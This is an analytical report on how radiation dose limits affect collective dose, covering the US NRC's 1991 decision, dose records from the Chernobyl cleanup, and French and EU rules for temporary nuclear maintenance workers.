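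However, the alternative was often a jumper, someone hired for a few days who costs much less than $53,000 and may bring an unused dose allowance for the whole quarter. A plant might then reasonably conclude that spreading the dose costs less than removing it, in which case the industry's reply is a fair prediction of what the plant will do. Whether lower limits raise the collective dose therefore depends a good deal on how easily plants can find temporary workers.

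### Brookhaven's study of 10, 20 and 50 mSv

In 1988 the NRC asked Brookhaven to study the effects of lower limits. Meinhold, who had harshly reviewed Melville's monograph, wrote the study, and the NRC published it in draft in January 1994. He criticised earlier studies for assuming that radiation levels, equipment and productivity would not improve. He wrote that a proper review had to cover the cost of lowering collective dose as well as the redistribution of existing exposure.

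He relied mainly on a questionnaire in the newsletter of the Health Physics Society, a professional body of nearly 6,000 radiation specialists. Seventeen replies came from nuclear power stations and three from their contractors. A committee of specialists, mostly from organisations that the limits would affect, then checked and extended the answers. The 50 mSv option also capped a worker's lifetime dose at 10 mSv for each year of age.

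| Annual limit | Power stations' view of collective dose | Contractors' view of collective dose | Estimated cost per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 15 expected a rise (5–30%), 1 a fall, 1 no change | 3 expected a rise (50–1,000%) | $1,000,000 |
| 20 mSv | 10 expected a rise (2–20%), 1 a fall, 6 no change | 2 expected a rise (50% and 100%), 1 no change | $200,000 |
| 50 mSv with the lifetime cap | 17 expected no change | 3 expected no change | $40,000, or $300,000 without exemptions for people already over the cap |

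The contractors had more to lose because their workers moved from one outage to the next. One power station reported that 50 to 100 of its contract workers received 10 to 20 mSv in one outage and worked up to five outages a year. A contractor wrote that the few employees above 10 mSv were its most skilled and efficient, so restricting them would increase the total dose. Another respondent expected contractors to hire more temporary staff, who would be slower and more likely to make mistakes that affected nuclear safety.

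This is weak evidence for a rise. Twenty organisations answered, all with an interest in the result, and one respondent complained that the power stations had not given an informed or representative response. The power stations' range of 2 to 20 percent is believable if they expected newcomers to work slowly and doses to be kept a safety margin below the limit. The contractors' much higher figures can only apply to their own crews.

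The cost estimate for a 20 mSv limit also looks too high. Brookhaven multiplied 3,369 person-rem a year by about $7,000 per person-rem and divided the result by 112 reactors. But 3,369 person-rem is close to the entire dose of the workers who received more than 20 mSv. Less than half of that dose was in excess of 20 mSv per worker, which brings the cost below $100,000 per reactor.

Meinhold's conclusion was more careful than the industry's reply. He wrote that a 20 mSv limit could raise or lower the collective dose, depending on how plants responded. Extensive use of robots, decontamination and plant modifications might lower it, while smaller changes might reduce only individual doses and leave the collective dose about the same. If plants changed nothing and did the same tasks, it would necessarily rise. He thought some existing plants might be unable to meet a 10 mSv limit without unreasonable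 expense, and he preferred a 50 mSv limit with the lifetime cap.

His committee also objected that under a 20 mSv limit, plants might put off some inspections and maintenance, including work that mattered for reactor safety. An analysis of workers' doses alone would leave out that risk.

### The 1991 decision to keep 50 mSv

The NRC settled the matter before Brookhaven had finished. It had begun revising its radiation rules in 1980 and had received more than 800 sets of comments on a 1986 proposal. In November 1990, Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the commissioners the final text (Taylor 1990, *Transmittal of Revised Part 20*).

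The NRC's rule, issued in May 1991, kept the limit at 50 mSv a year. It followed the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, which had set that limit, and guidance to federal agencies that President Reagan had approved in 1987. By the time the rule was issued, a reanalysis of data on the Japanese atomic bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk of radiation, and the ICRP had lowered its limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, in recommendations published that January.

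Part of the reasoning, according to Taylor, was that the NRC wanted its licensees to use protection comparable to that of federal agencies, and expected the limit and ALARA together to protect workers significantly better than the limit alone. In 1987 the ICRP had said that the new risk data did not yet justify changing the limits for workers, and that limits should matter less where people practised ALARA. Taylor acknowledged that the ICRP had since changed its position. Starting again would presumably have delayed a rule already ten years in the making.

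The rule was still stricter than the one it replaced. It abolished the quarterly allowance of 30 mSv, which had let some workers receive 120 mSv in a year. This hardly affected the power plants, because the utilities had already brought everyone under the future limit. The NRC recorded 391 reactor workers above 50 mSv in 1980, 169 in 1983, 2 in 1985 and none in the following ten years. The utilities' collective dose had also fallen over the same period.

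### How far the total fell

For 1983 and 1995, the table uses the annual figures in Thomas and Hagemeyer. The 2024 figures come from the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, with the NRC's corrected number of workers. They cover all licensees that must report to the NRC, so the table also gives 1995 figures for this wider group. Reactor workers received 87 percent of the group's dose in 1995.

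| Year and group | Collective dose | Workers with a measurable dose | Average dose | Dose per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, power reactors | 56,472 person-rem | 79,604 | 7.1 mSv | 753 person-rem |
| 1995, power reactors | 21,674 person-rem | 70,986 | 3.1 mSv | 199 person-rem |
| 1995, all reporting licensees | 24,884 person-rem | 77,737 | 3.2 mSv | not applicable |
| 2024, all reporting licensees | 6,816 person-rem | 42,352 | 1.6 mSv | not applicable |

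The dose per reactor continued to fall after 1995. The NRC put it at 84 person-rem in 2011, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2022* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2024) put it at 55 in 2022. A typical reactor now exposes its workers to less than a tenth of the total dose that a typical reactor did in 1983.

Spreading can't explain the fall in dose. If plants had shared the same dose among more people, the dose per reactor would have stayed level or risen, and the number of workers per reactor would have gone up. That number fell from about 1,060 in 1983 to 650 in 1995. The number of people above 20 mSv fell from about 8,500 to 713, or 1 percent of those with a measurable dose. Plants also more than doubled their total electricity output, so the dose per megawatt-year fell by 84 percent.

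The NRC concluded from these figures that plants can keep individual doses down without increasing the collective dose. The record shows that both can fall together, but not what a compulsory 20 mSv limit would have done in 1983, when many more workers were above that level and plants had not yet made the cheap improvements.

### Correcting for workers counted at several plants

The worker numbers and averages in the table are corrected for people reported by more than one plant. The NRC matches records by each worker's identification number, so somebody with 8 mSv at each of three plants counts once, at 24 mSv. This correction lowers the number of workers and raises the average dose, but doesn't change the collective dose.

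In 1995, 17,153 people worked for two or more licensees. Correcting for this raised the average measurable dose across all licensees from 2.6 to 3.2 mSv (0.26 to 0.32 rem). The NRC counted 130 reactor workers above 20 mSv when it simply added up the plants' reports, and 713 after the correction.

The correction has grown over time. Without it, the number of reactor workers would have been 8 percent too high in 1983 and 23 percent too high in 1995. For all licensees in 2024, the number would have been 40 percent too high, and the average dose would have been 1.1 mSv instead of 1.6. A growing share of the workforce probably moves between plants, though better matching of records may account for some of the change. The uncorrected averages would make individual doses appear to have fallen faster than they did.

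### Why the collective dose fell

Part of the fall reversed an earlier rise. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC ordered safety modifications at every plant, and much of that work took place in radiation areas. The dose per reactor rose from 497 person-rem in 1978 to 791 in 1980, then fell as plants finished the work in the mid-1980s. The dose in 1995 was 74 percent lower than in 1983, but 60 percent lower than in 1978.

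The more lasting improvements began with reducing cobalt, the main source of radiation around the steam generators. Plants bought replacement tubing, pumps and control-rod parts that contained less of it. They also kept the water slightly alkaline, which slows the corrosion that releases cobalt, and added a little zinc, which leaves less room for cobalt in the film inside the pipes. Where the film had already formed, plants could dissolve it before the repair crews arrived.

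Better fuel helped lower the total dose. Manufacturers made fuel rods that leaked less often, so less radioactive iodine and caesium escaped into the water. They also made fuel that lasted longer, so plants could refuel every 18 to 24 months instead of roughly once a year. Fewer refuellings meant that workers received less dose from opening the reactor, moving the fuel and closing the reactor.

Robots took over some of the work in the channel heads, including tube inspections and repairs that had required so many jumpers. A simpler machine tightened or loosened many of the bolts on the reactor lid at once, so crews spent less time beside the lid. Brookhaven estimated the dose reduction at up to 1,600 person-rem for a site with two reactors, at a cost of $940,000.

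Workers receive most of their dose while the reactor is shut down for refuelling and maintenance, so fewer and shorter outages should reduce it. American reactors produced 59 percent of their maximum output in 1983 and 82 percent in 1995, partly because they spent less time out of service. But outage length does not reliably predict the dose from one year to the next. The NRC reports that in 2021 total outage hours fell by 53 percent while the dose per reactor rose by 11 percent, to 57 person-rem. The increase was within the normal variation, but the work people do during an outage evidently affects the dose more than the outage's length does.

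Plants also began to manage dose job by job. A planner estimates the collective dose of a task in advance, supervisors compare the running total with the estimate, and a large overrun leads to a review. This works only if somebody is prepared to stop the job, and at San Onofre the work had continued far beyond the initial dose estimate. A job's dose budget includes the overhead dose from each extra worker, so a supervisor cannot meet it by sending in more people, as he or she could with an individual limit.

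The industry then applied the same idea to whole plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island, set goals for collective dose and compared plants with them. The NRC's annual reports ranked every plant by name. In 1995 the middle half of pressurised-water reactors had between 102 and 207 person-rem each, so a manager whose reactor had 400 could hardly attribute the difference to the technology. Since 1992, utilities and regulators have also exchanged methods through the Information System on Occupational Exposure, an international network that covers 31 countries, according to ISOE (2025).

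### Rules, costs and peer pressure

A plant that missed the industry institute's goals broke no regulation. Before the 1991 revision, the regulations also said only that licensees *should* keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The revision made this compulsory, and plants had until January 1994 to comply. By 1991 the dose per reactor had already fallen to 257 person-rem, about a third of the 1983 figure. The NRC had encouraged ALARA for years and credited it with the decline. That is fair if ALARA means the practice in general, but the binding rule came too late to have caused most of the decline.

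Financial incentives probably did more to lower the total dose. A utility must replace the electricity that a closed reactor would have produced, so a tool that shortens an outage can pay for itself even if nobody assigns a value to the dose. But plants did assign dose a monetary value, based mostly on the cost of hiring more workers once the existing ones had reached their internal limits.

Utilities also set those internal limits in response to outside pressure. In a utility survey published in 1991, 21 of the 27 respondents reported limits below the legal maximum, most often 40 or 45 mSv a year. Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that utilities had spent heavily during the 1980s to reduce doses, partly because they expected the legal limits to fall. If so, the prospect of lower limits helped reduce the collective dose, although the industry had predicted that imposing them would increase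 it.

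## Replacing workers at a fixed dose in the Chernobyl cleanup

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the authorities sent each cleanup worker home and replaced him when his recorded dose reached the individual limit. Many of these workers were army reservists. Chumak, Krjuchkov and colleagues, in *Dosimetric Monitoring at Time of Chernobyl Clean-up*, write that the system depended on a practically unlimited supply of people for unskilled work. American contractors, by contrast, had to pay jumpers enough to attract them.

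For most workers the limit was 250 mSv in 1986, 100 mSv in 1987 and 50 mSv a year from 1988, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a report by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). Army commanders planned for 500 mSv per soldier until 21 May 1986, when the defence minister halved the limit, according to *Official and Real Doses of Participants of Elimination of Consequences* (Kryuchkov, Illyin and colleagues, 2016). According to army manuals, 500 mSv within four days would not make a soldier ill or unfit for action. The same paper dates the cut from 250 to 100 mSv to March 1987, so a reservist who arrived that January could still receive 250 mSv.

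The Moscow Times (2011) reported that workers also had to leave after receiving 2 roentgen in a day. That is about 20 mSv, although the newspaper converted it to 240 mSv. Belyakov, a reservist interviewed by the newspaper, worked 23 shifts at the plant. At 20 mSv a shift, he would have passed the overall limit of 250 mSv on the thirteenth, so either most of his shifts were well below the daily cap or nobody enforced the overall limit.

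### Clearing the roof

The explosion threw pieces of the reactor core, mainly graphite, onto the plant's roofs. The Soviets first tried machines, including converted moon rovers and radio-controlled bulldozers. Anderson reports in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* that Yuri Semiolenko, the official in charge of decontamination, later told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the machines had failed because of radiation, moisture and debris. Semiolenko also said that American robots could have reduced the human toll, but that bureaucratic failings and the lack of a cooperation agreement had kept them out.

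Soldiers and reservists then did the work by hand. History vs. Hollywood's *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof* reports that 3,828 men took part and that each spent at most two minutes on the roof and never went back. This is a popular website, so the count may not be exact. The men wore homemade protection cut from lead sheets, and some pieces of debris took several of them to move. Nikolai Tarakanov, the general in command, told RTD, a Russian documentary channel, that his soldiers could receive up to 20 rem (200 mSv) and that a few received more. The 200 mSv limit was 50 mSv below the general limit.

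A man who receives 200 mSv in two minutes is exposed to an average dose rate of 6,000 mSv an hour, thirty times the rate around the manway of an American steam generator. Anderson gives 1,000 rads an hour, or roughly 10,000 mSv an hour, for the ruined reactor, though not for the roof specifically. At that rate, a man would receive 200 mSv in 72 seconds. The two figures are compatible because dose rates on the site changed sharply over a few metres. Cardis, Krjuchkov and colleagues (2003), in *Reconstruction of Doses for Chernobyl Liquidators*, gathered 1,364 readings from the roofs alone ("liquidators" is the Soviet name for the cleanup workers).

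Overhead dose matters a great deal in a field this strong. Suppose every man received the full 200 mSv and spent 30 of his 120 seconds running to the debris and back, at the same dose rate. Each man's overhead dose was then 50 mSv, and the collective dose for the whole job was 766 person-sieverts. A limit of 100 mSv would have increased the number of men needed to 11,484 and raised the collective dose by half, to 1,148 person-sieverts. With a limit of 50 mSv, the run alone would have used up each man's allowance, so the Soviets would have had to find a working machine or leave the debris where it was.

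### The size of the workforce and its dose

UNSCEAR estimates that about 530,000 recovery workers received an average dose of 117 mSv between 1986 and 1990, for a collective dose of 61,200 person-sieverts. That is more than a hundred times the collective dose at all American power reactors in 1983. About 600 emergency workers also responded on the first day, and 134 of them developed acute radiation sickness.

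UNSCEAR reports the workers' doses in milligrays. For the radiation at Chernobyl, analysts usually treat these as equal to millisieverts.

| Year | Individual limit | Average recorded dose | Share of collective dose | Workers with a recorded dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 250 mSv | 150 mSv | 73% | 35% |
| 1987 | 100 mSv | 100 mSv | 22% | 64% |
| 1988–1990 | 50 mSv a year | 40–50 mSv | 5% | about 64% |

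Average doses fell along with the limits, but UNSCEAR attributes the fall partly to lower radiation levels. In 1987 the average equalled the limit, so some workers very likely exceeded it. Workers who started before the limit changed in March probably account for some of the excess.

Monitoring took months to set up, so nearly two thirds of the 1986 workers have no recorded dose, and most of the collective dose was received that year. Part of the total therefore presumably assumes that workers without records received doses similar to the recorded ones. UNSCEAR warns that the total may be too high. At the ICRP's fatal cancer risk of 5 percent per sievert, 61,200 person-sieverts would mean about 3,000 deaths, and halving the doses would prevent about 1,500 of them.

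### How a worker got a recorded dose

Professional nuclear workers generally wore personal dosimeters. Most military workers had their doses estimated in one of two other ways. Either one member of a group wore a dosimeter and that reading was recorded for everyone in the group, or a dosimetrist calculated the dose before the group set out, multiplying the dose rate at the work site by the planned duration of the job, and entered the result for each member. UNSCEAR puts the possible error at up to 50 percent for a personal dosimeter worn properly, a factor of 3 for the group reading and a factor of 5 for the advance calculation.

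Chumak and colleagues mailed short questionnaires to 13,820 registered workers in five regions of Ukraine to find out how common each method was. About a third replied, and 86 percent of those were reservists. More than 90 percent of the reservists' doses came from the group reading or the advance calculation, and fewer than 9 percent of the reservists had worn their own dosimeter.

The resulting averages are hard to believe. According to Cardis and colleagues, the average recorded dose in 1986 was about 200 mSv for soldiers and interior ministry troops, but 70 mSv for the civilian staff of US-605, the organisation that built the "sarcophagus" over the destroyed reactor. These staff worked right beside the reactor, whereas many soldiers guarded roads or decontaminated villages.

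### Reconstructing doses from a worker's route

Medical researchers needed better dose figures, so an international group developed a method called RADRUE. An interviewer uses maps and photographs to help a cleanup worker remember where he worked, how he travelled and how long he stayed in each place. Specialists who know the site turn his answers into a route. A program then combines the route with thousands of radiation measurements to estimate his total dose and its uncertainty.

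Kryuchkov and colleagues compared the official doses for 1986 in the Russian registry with reconstructed doses for 699 workers from Ukraine, Russia and the Baltic states:

| Dose in 1986 | Official doses | Reconstructed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mSv | 7% | 30% |
| 10–50 mSv | 16% | 27% |
| 50–100 mSv | 29% | 12% |
| 100–250 mSv | 47% | 18% |
| 250–500 mSv | 1% | 10% |
| Over 500 mSv | 0% | 3% |

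The official doses are too high for most people and too low for the most exposed. The reconstructed doses averaged 104 mSv, while the official doses averaged 169 mSv in the Russian registry and 185 mSv in the Ukrainian one. But 13 percent of the reconstructed doses exceeded the 250 mSv limit, compared with 1 percent of the official ones.

The two columns cover different people and measure slightly different things. The reconstructed figures are doses to the bone marrow, while the official ones are closer to the dose at the surface of the body, which UNSCEAR says is 1.2 to 1.8 times the dose to deeper organs. This difference could account for much of the gap between the averages, but not for the gap between the medians, which were about 190 mSv in the registries and 45 mSv in the reconstruction. Converting the reconstructed doses to surface doses would put even more people above 250 mSv.

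A comparison by workplace casts more doubt on the official doses. Military workers who had been on the plant site, including its roofs and main building, had official doses averaging 125 mSv. Those who had worked only in the surrounding zones averaged 99 mSv, although dose rates there were 100 to 100,000 times lower. The reconstructed doses averaged 80 mSv for the plant site group and 16 mSv for the surrounding zones group.

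Some official doses are implausibly high. The head of a regiment's supply services spent four weeks organising freight from the river port in the town of Chernobyl and never came within four kilometres of the plant. His military record lists a dose of 251 mSv, but Kryuchkov and colleagues calculated 14 mSv. A soldier who mostly stood guard at a crossroads in the same town had an official dose of 500 mSv, the limit that the army had dropped before he arrived. His reconstructed dose was also 14 mSv.

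In 17 percent of cases, the official and reconstructed doses differed by more than about a factor of ten, and the official dose was far more often the higher. Many workers with inflated official doses had staff or supply jobs, and others did heavy, dirty work with hardly any radiation. Where the official dose was much too low, it usually covered only part of the worker's work.

Other researchers have found the same problem. The National Cancer Institute's *Technical Description of RADRUE* describes the official doses as generally biased upwards. *Estimation of radiation gonadal doses for the American–Ukrainian trio study* covers cleanup workers, evacuees and their children. About a quarter of its 298 families moved to a different exposure category after the researchers reconstructed their doses.

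Dose reconstruction also has errors, because it depends on what people remember. Drozdovitch, Chizhov and Chumak (2022), in *Reliability of Questionnaire-Based Dose Reconstruction*, found that human error shifted most workers' estimates by up to a factor of three in either direction. An error of that size is serious for any one person's dose, but much too small to explain the difference between 14 and 251 mSv.

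### Why the official doses bunch at the limit

The official doses cluster around the limits. Kryuchkov and colleagues found peaks at 250, 100 and 50 mSv, the limits for successive periods. Chumak and colleagues found that many of the reservists' doses for 1986 were just below 250 mSv, with a sharp drop above it. They also found round figures in about 65 percent of entries.

Two explanations fit this pattern. Clerks may have recorded acceptable doses regardless of the real ones. Or commanders may have tracked doses strictly and sent each man home when he reached the limit, which would make the recorded doses cluster there. Imprecise methods would then explain the round figures.

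Chumak and colleagues favoured the explanation that reservists were strictly removed once they reached the fixed dose. Their best evidence is that the men's lengths of stay do not cluster at whole weeks or months, as they should if the men had served fixed terms and had invented doses recorded for them. The researchers also divided each man's dose by his days of service and found that the daily doses followed a smooth curve typical of ordinary radiation work. A statistical test for distortion in the distribution suggested that at most 10 percent of the entries were artificial.

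The argument from daily doses is weaker than it looks, because even if a clerk had written 250 mSv for everybody, dividing that number by widely varying stays would have produced a broad spread of daily doses. The lengths of stay are better evidence, but they show only that men left when their *recorded* dose reached the limit. UNSCEAR cites Ukrainian studies that found that 90 to 95 percent of military dose records were unlikely to be falsified, but that the doses in them were too high by about a factor of two.

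Calculating doses in advance can make the recorded doses bunch together even when no one is dishonest. An officer who wants to use a man's whole allowance on the roof calculates how many seconds the man can stay there, and can then record the planned dose. A man who lingers beside a block of graphite gets the same entry as one who runs straight back. The recorded doses therefore peak at the planned dose, while the real doses are spread on both sides of it.

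Some dose entries were probably falsified too. When the army halved its limit in May 1986, the average official dose of newly arrived soldiers did not fall, although it fell clearly after the reductions of 1987 and 1988. Kryuchkov and colleagues suspect that units had never really applied the 500 mSv limit, and they also doubt the entries for May 1986. The supply chief's recorded dose of 251 mSv is hard to explain by any calculation based on his work. The most likely explanation is that commanders did send people home at the limit, and that most entries came from crude but genuine estimates while a minority were made to fit the limit.

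The sarcophagus builders, who wore personal dosimeters, provide a partial check. Their doses for 1986 have no peaks at the high end, but their average dose was much lower, so fewer of them would have reached the limit anyway.

### Who gains from a wrong entry

When reaching a dose limit ends somebody's job, people have reasons to misstate the dose. American jumpers had a reason to underreport it because they wanted the next job, while Soviet reservists had a reason to overreport it because they could go home once they reached the limit. Paying a bonus for every extra shift also encourages people to hide dose, and paying them for reaching the limit encourages them to inflate it.

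Supervisors had their own reasons to falsify dose records. If a man had received 400 mSv, his officer could enter 249 mSv to avoid documenting a violation. An officer with one good crane operator might enter low doses to keep him at work. Personal dosimeters make it harder to invent figures, but people can tamper with them. UNSCEAR lists deliberate over- and underexposure of dosimeters among the sources of error at Chernobyl, and some workers at Fukushima Daiichi later covered theirs with lead.

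Misstated doses also change how many people a job needs. If a reservist's recorded dose was twice his real one, he left after receiving half of what the limit allowed, and a replacement had to travel in, learn the task and receive the rest of the dose. If his recorded dose was too low, he kept working past the limit, and the official figures did not show this.

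## French and European rules for temporary and outside workers

Most of the people who maintain French reactors work for contractors, and many travel from plant to plant as American jumpers did. French law restricts how quickly short-term workers may use up their annual dose allowance and bars them from the most radioactive areas. European law also requires a dose record that stays with each worker when they change employers. None of these rules limits the collective dose.

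### How contractors came to do the maintenance

Électricité de France (EDF) runs all 57 of France's power reactors. In *A Dampierre, avec les "nomades" du nucléaire*, a Le Monde report from a plant on the Loire, Gérard (2011) writes that EDF began subcontracting maintenance systematically in the 1980s. The plant had 1,200 employees, and several hundred contract workers joined them for the annual shutdown of one reactor. About 20,000 such "nuclear nomads" followed the shutdowns around the country, some living in caravans.

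A French reactor stops for refuelling every 12 to 18 months, and much of its maintenance has to happen during the few weeks or months it is shut down. Sauvons le climat, a group that supports nuclear power, counts 17,500 outside workers a year in radiation areas, alongside 9,500 EDF maintenance employees. A parliamentary inquiry in 2018 estimated that about 30 percent of subcontractors' employees stay at one site and the rest travel. Cadalen, Laisney and colleagues (2026) cite that estimate in *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer le statut et les conditions*, in support of a bill to restrict the practice. IMT's *Nuclear energy* points out that not all outside workers are in insecure jobs, since some have permanent contracts with their own employers.

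### Who receives the dose

The usual estimate that contractors receive 80 percent of the collective dose comes from Annie Thébaud-Mony, a sociologist at France's national health research institute. She studied maintenance work for six years and published a book about it in 2000. In *Is the era of electronuclear power drawing to a close?*, Turshen (2011) reviewed the English edition, *Nuclear Servitude*, and reports that Thébaud-Mony interviewed workers, company doctors, inspectors, union representatives and engineers.

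The newest national figures, from the French nuclear regulator ASNR's *La radioprotection des travailleurs* (2025), group workers by type of activity, not by employer. "Logistics and maintenance" roughly corresponds to contractors, and "power reactors" roughly corresponds to EDF's own staff. The average for power reactors is calculated from ASNR's percentages.

| Nuclear workers in 2024 | Share of workers | Share of collective dose | Average dose | Highest dose |
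|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and maintenance | 39% | 71% | 1.02 mSv | 19.59 mSv |
| Power reactors | 27% | 14% | about 0.3 mSv | 12.80 mSv |

The whole nuclear sector, which includes fuel plants and dismantling, had a collective dose of 49.76 person-sieverts. Logistics and maintenance accounted for about five sixths of these two groups' combined dose, so the old figure of 80 percent still looks about right.

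Thébaud-Mony also told Gérard that contractors receive 10 to 15 times as much dose over a career as EDF employees. That is hard to reconcile with contractors receiving 80 percent of the total dose. Gérard describes the two workforces as almost equal in size, so an 80 percent share would make the average contractor's dose about four times as high. The 2024 figures give a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio of 10 to 15 may be true of the most exposed trades.

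Doses at the plants are now fairly low. Between 2015 and 2025, the annual collective dose per reactor stayed between 0.61 and 0.76 person-sieverts (61 to 76 person-rem), according to ASNR (2026). That is slightly more than the American figure of 55 person-rem for 2022. In 2025, about 78 percent of workers at EDF's plants received less than 1 mSv, and nobody exceeded 20 mSv.

### Thébaud-Mony's argument and EDF's reply

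Thébaud-Mony argues that EDF organised the work to manage employment by dose. A shutdown exposes maintenance workers to a lot of radiation in a short time. She told Gérard that EDF could not complete the maintenance within the annual limits using only permanent staff. Employees who had used up their dose allowance would still be on the payroll but unable to enter radiation areas. EDF therefore chose, in her words, to "outsource the risk". A contractor can replace a worker who has reached the limit, so an outside worker's job depends on how much of their allowance is left.

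Syndex (2017), a consultancy that advises employee representatives, also considers "dose management" very important for understanding why the nuclear industry subcontracts.

EDF gave the regulator different reasons, saying that it needs rare skills and has to cope with seasonal peaks in work. It also applies the same dose rules to everybody. In 2011 its internal limit was 16 mSv a year, and anyone who passed it moved to work outside the radiation areas. EDF's *Contamination externe corporelle d’un intervenant* (2025) gave thresholds of 13 mSv in the previous 12 months for closer monitoring and 18 mSv for suspension of access.

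Contractors would receive most of the dose under either account, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show which is right. According to a panel from an ASNR exhibition (2026), contractors also do 80 percent of the work on nuclear sites. This suggests that they receive most of the dose simply because they do most of the work, but it doesn't explain why EDF gave them the work.

By a rough calculation, the annual dose limit alone would not force EDF to use outside workers on anything like the present scale. At recent doses per reactor, the collective dose from 57 reactors is about 35 to 43 person-sieverts a year. If EDF's 9,500 maintenance employees received all of it, they would average around 4 mSv each. Some specialists would receive far more, and EDF would still have peaks in work to cover.

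Thébaud-Mony's argument was probably stronger for the 1980s and 1990s, when doses were higher. One pipefitter told Gérard that people had taken "a lot of doses" in the mid-1980s. Her argument still fits some tasks better than EDF's does. Cadalen and colleagues write that the crews who decontaminate plants are among the most exposed and mostly work for subcontractors, although cleaning is neither a rare skill nor a purely seasonal need.

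### An annual limit in proportion to the contract

OPPBTP's *Article R4451-6 du Code du travail* (2024) gives the French limit on effective dose as 20 mSv over any twelve consecutive months. Because the twelve months can start on any day, a worker cannot receive the full 20 mSv in December and again in January. But this limit alone would allow an employer to hire someone for three months, expose them to the full 20 mSv and then let them go.

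A further rule discourages that. OPPBTP's *Article L1243-12 du Code du travail* (2022) gives the text for workers on fixed-term contracts. When the contract ends, the employer must compare the worker's dose with the annual limit scaled to the contract's length. For a contract of m months, the scaled limit is

20 · m / 12 mSv

which gives 5 mSv for three months. If the worker has received more, the employer must offer to extend the contract until the total dose is no higher than the limit for the whole period, extension included.

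Suppose the worker finishes the three months with 8 mSv. It takes 4.8 months to "earn" 8 mSv, so the employer must offer another 1.8 months without radiation work. If the worker goes on receiving r mSv a month during the extension, a dose of D mSv after three months requires an extension of

(D − 5) / (20/12 − r)

months. No extension is long enough if r reaches 1.67 mSv a month.

| Dose after three months | Extension with no further dose | Extension at 0.5 mSv a month |
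|---|---|---|
| 5 mSv | none | none |
| 8 mSv | 1.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 mSv | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 20 mSv | 9 months | impossible, since the worker has already reached the annual limit |

Temporary work agencies have the same duty to their workers. *Article L1251-34 du Code du travail* (OPPBTP, 2023) requires the agency to offer one or more new contracts that start within three working days of the end of the last one. The company that uses the worker must also send the agency an individual dose assessment before the job starts (French Business Law, *Article R4451-55 of the French Labour Code*).

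Exceeding the scaled limit of 5 mSv does not end the job, but the employer must offer a further 0.6 months of employment for each extra millisievert. This extra employment costs a twentieth of a year's wages per millisievert, the same as for a permanent worker who earns a year's wages and can receive up to 20 mSv in that year. Under the French rule, a jumper who received 12.5 mSv in a week would have been entitled to an offer of seven and a half months' employment in total.

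This also changes the incentive to misreport. Unlike a jumper, a French temporary worker who passes the scaled limit should get more work, so the employer now benefits from a low recorded dose. An employer might also ignore the rule. Breaking it for a fixed-term worker carries a fine of 3,750 euros, according to French Business Law's *Article L1248-9 of the French Labour Code*, and a nine-month extension would cost far more. A repeat offence carries a fine of 7,500 euros and six months in prison.

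The rule doesn't stop an employer from hiring more people. For example, a job with a productive dose of 300 person-mSv and an overhead dose of 0.5 mSv per worker needs 16 people at 20 mSv each, for a collective dose of 308 person-mSv. At 5 mSv each, it needs 67 people on three-month contracts, and the collective dose rises 8 percent to about 334 person-mSv. The employer doesn't have to extend any of those contracts. A worker can also take 5 mSv in each of four three-month jobs and reach 20 mSv in a year. And since the rule applies only to fixed-term and agency contracts, a contractor's permanent employees can still receive the whole year's allowance in a few weeks.

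### The ban on work at very high dose rates

French employers may not use fixed-term or agency workers where the radiation dose rate is above 2 mSv per hour. The ban is in article D. 4154-1 of the labour code, which lists dangerous work that neither group may do.

The article used to refer to the hourly dose rate. An employer relied on that wording before France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2013), when contesting an order to compensate a maintenance worker for potential endangerment. A decree of June 2018 revised the conditions to account for newer equipment, according to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2018-438 du 4 juin 2018* (2018). The test is now the dose a person could receive over a full hour, which works better for machines that emit radiation in short pulses.

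EDF applies the ban by keeping these workers out of its "orange" and "red" zones, the most radioactive parts of a plant. It told Gérard this ensures that those who enter have proper training and medical monitoring.

The ban would have ended jumping as American contractors practised it, since the dose rate even on the platform outside a steam generator was about six times the threshold. A French contractor has to send permanent employees to such places. They are likely to work faster than newcomers, and because they cost more to replace, their employer has more reason to pay for shielding or a robot.

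Below the threshold, temporary workers can still accumulate dose quickly, so their protection depends on the scaled limit. At just under 2 mSv an hour, a three-month worker reaches the scaled limit of 5 mSv in about two and a half hours and would reach the full annual limit in about ten. The ban also depends on the type of contract, not the employer, so EDF can pass its most radioactive jobs to contractors' permanent employees.

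### A dose record that follows the worker

Both French rules work only if somebody knows what dose the worker has already received. Olivier Boulanger, a weld inspector whom Gérard met near the Loire plant, was about to leave for two weeks at a power station in South Africa. A worker like him may work at a dozen sites and change employers.

European law first dealt with "outside workers" in Directive 90/641/Euratom, adopted in 1990. It covered people who worked in another company's controlled areas and were likely to receive more than three tenths of the dose limit, whether their own employer had hired them temporarily or permanently. Member states had to give these workers protection equivalent to that of the operator's permanent staff. Member states also had to set up a national network for dose records or, until they had one, issue each outside worker with a personal document that nobody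 else could use.

Directive 2013/59/Euratom replaced the 1990 directive along with several others, as ASN (2024), the regulator's predecessor, recorded. Article 51 now covers any exposed worker who is not an employee of the site's operator. It divides the duties as follows:

- Before the job, the worker's employer supplies the operator with the person's medical classification and earlier dose results through the national data system.
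- Before letting a worker who may receive more than 6 mSv a year into a controlled area, the operator checks that the person is medically fit. It must also make sure that outside workers have had training specific to the site and have the right protective equipment and dosimeters.
- After the job, the operator records the period and the dose.

An operator thus cannot leave all of this to subcontractors, which matters when there are many. Cadalen and colleagues cite an expert report that found ten levels of subcontracting at the Paluel plant in 2016, when a steam generator fell during its replacement. French rules normally allow only two levels.

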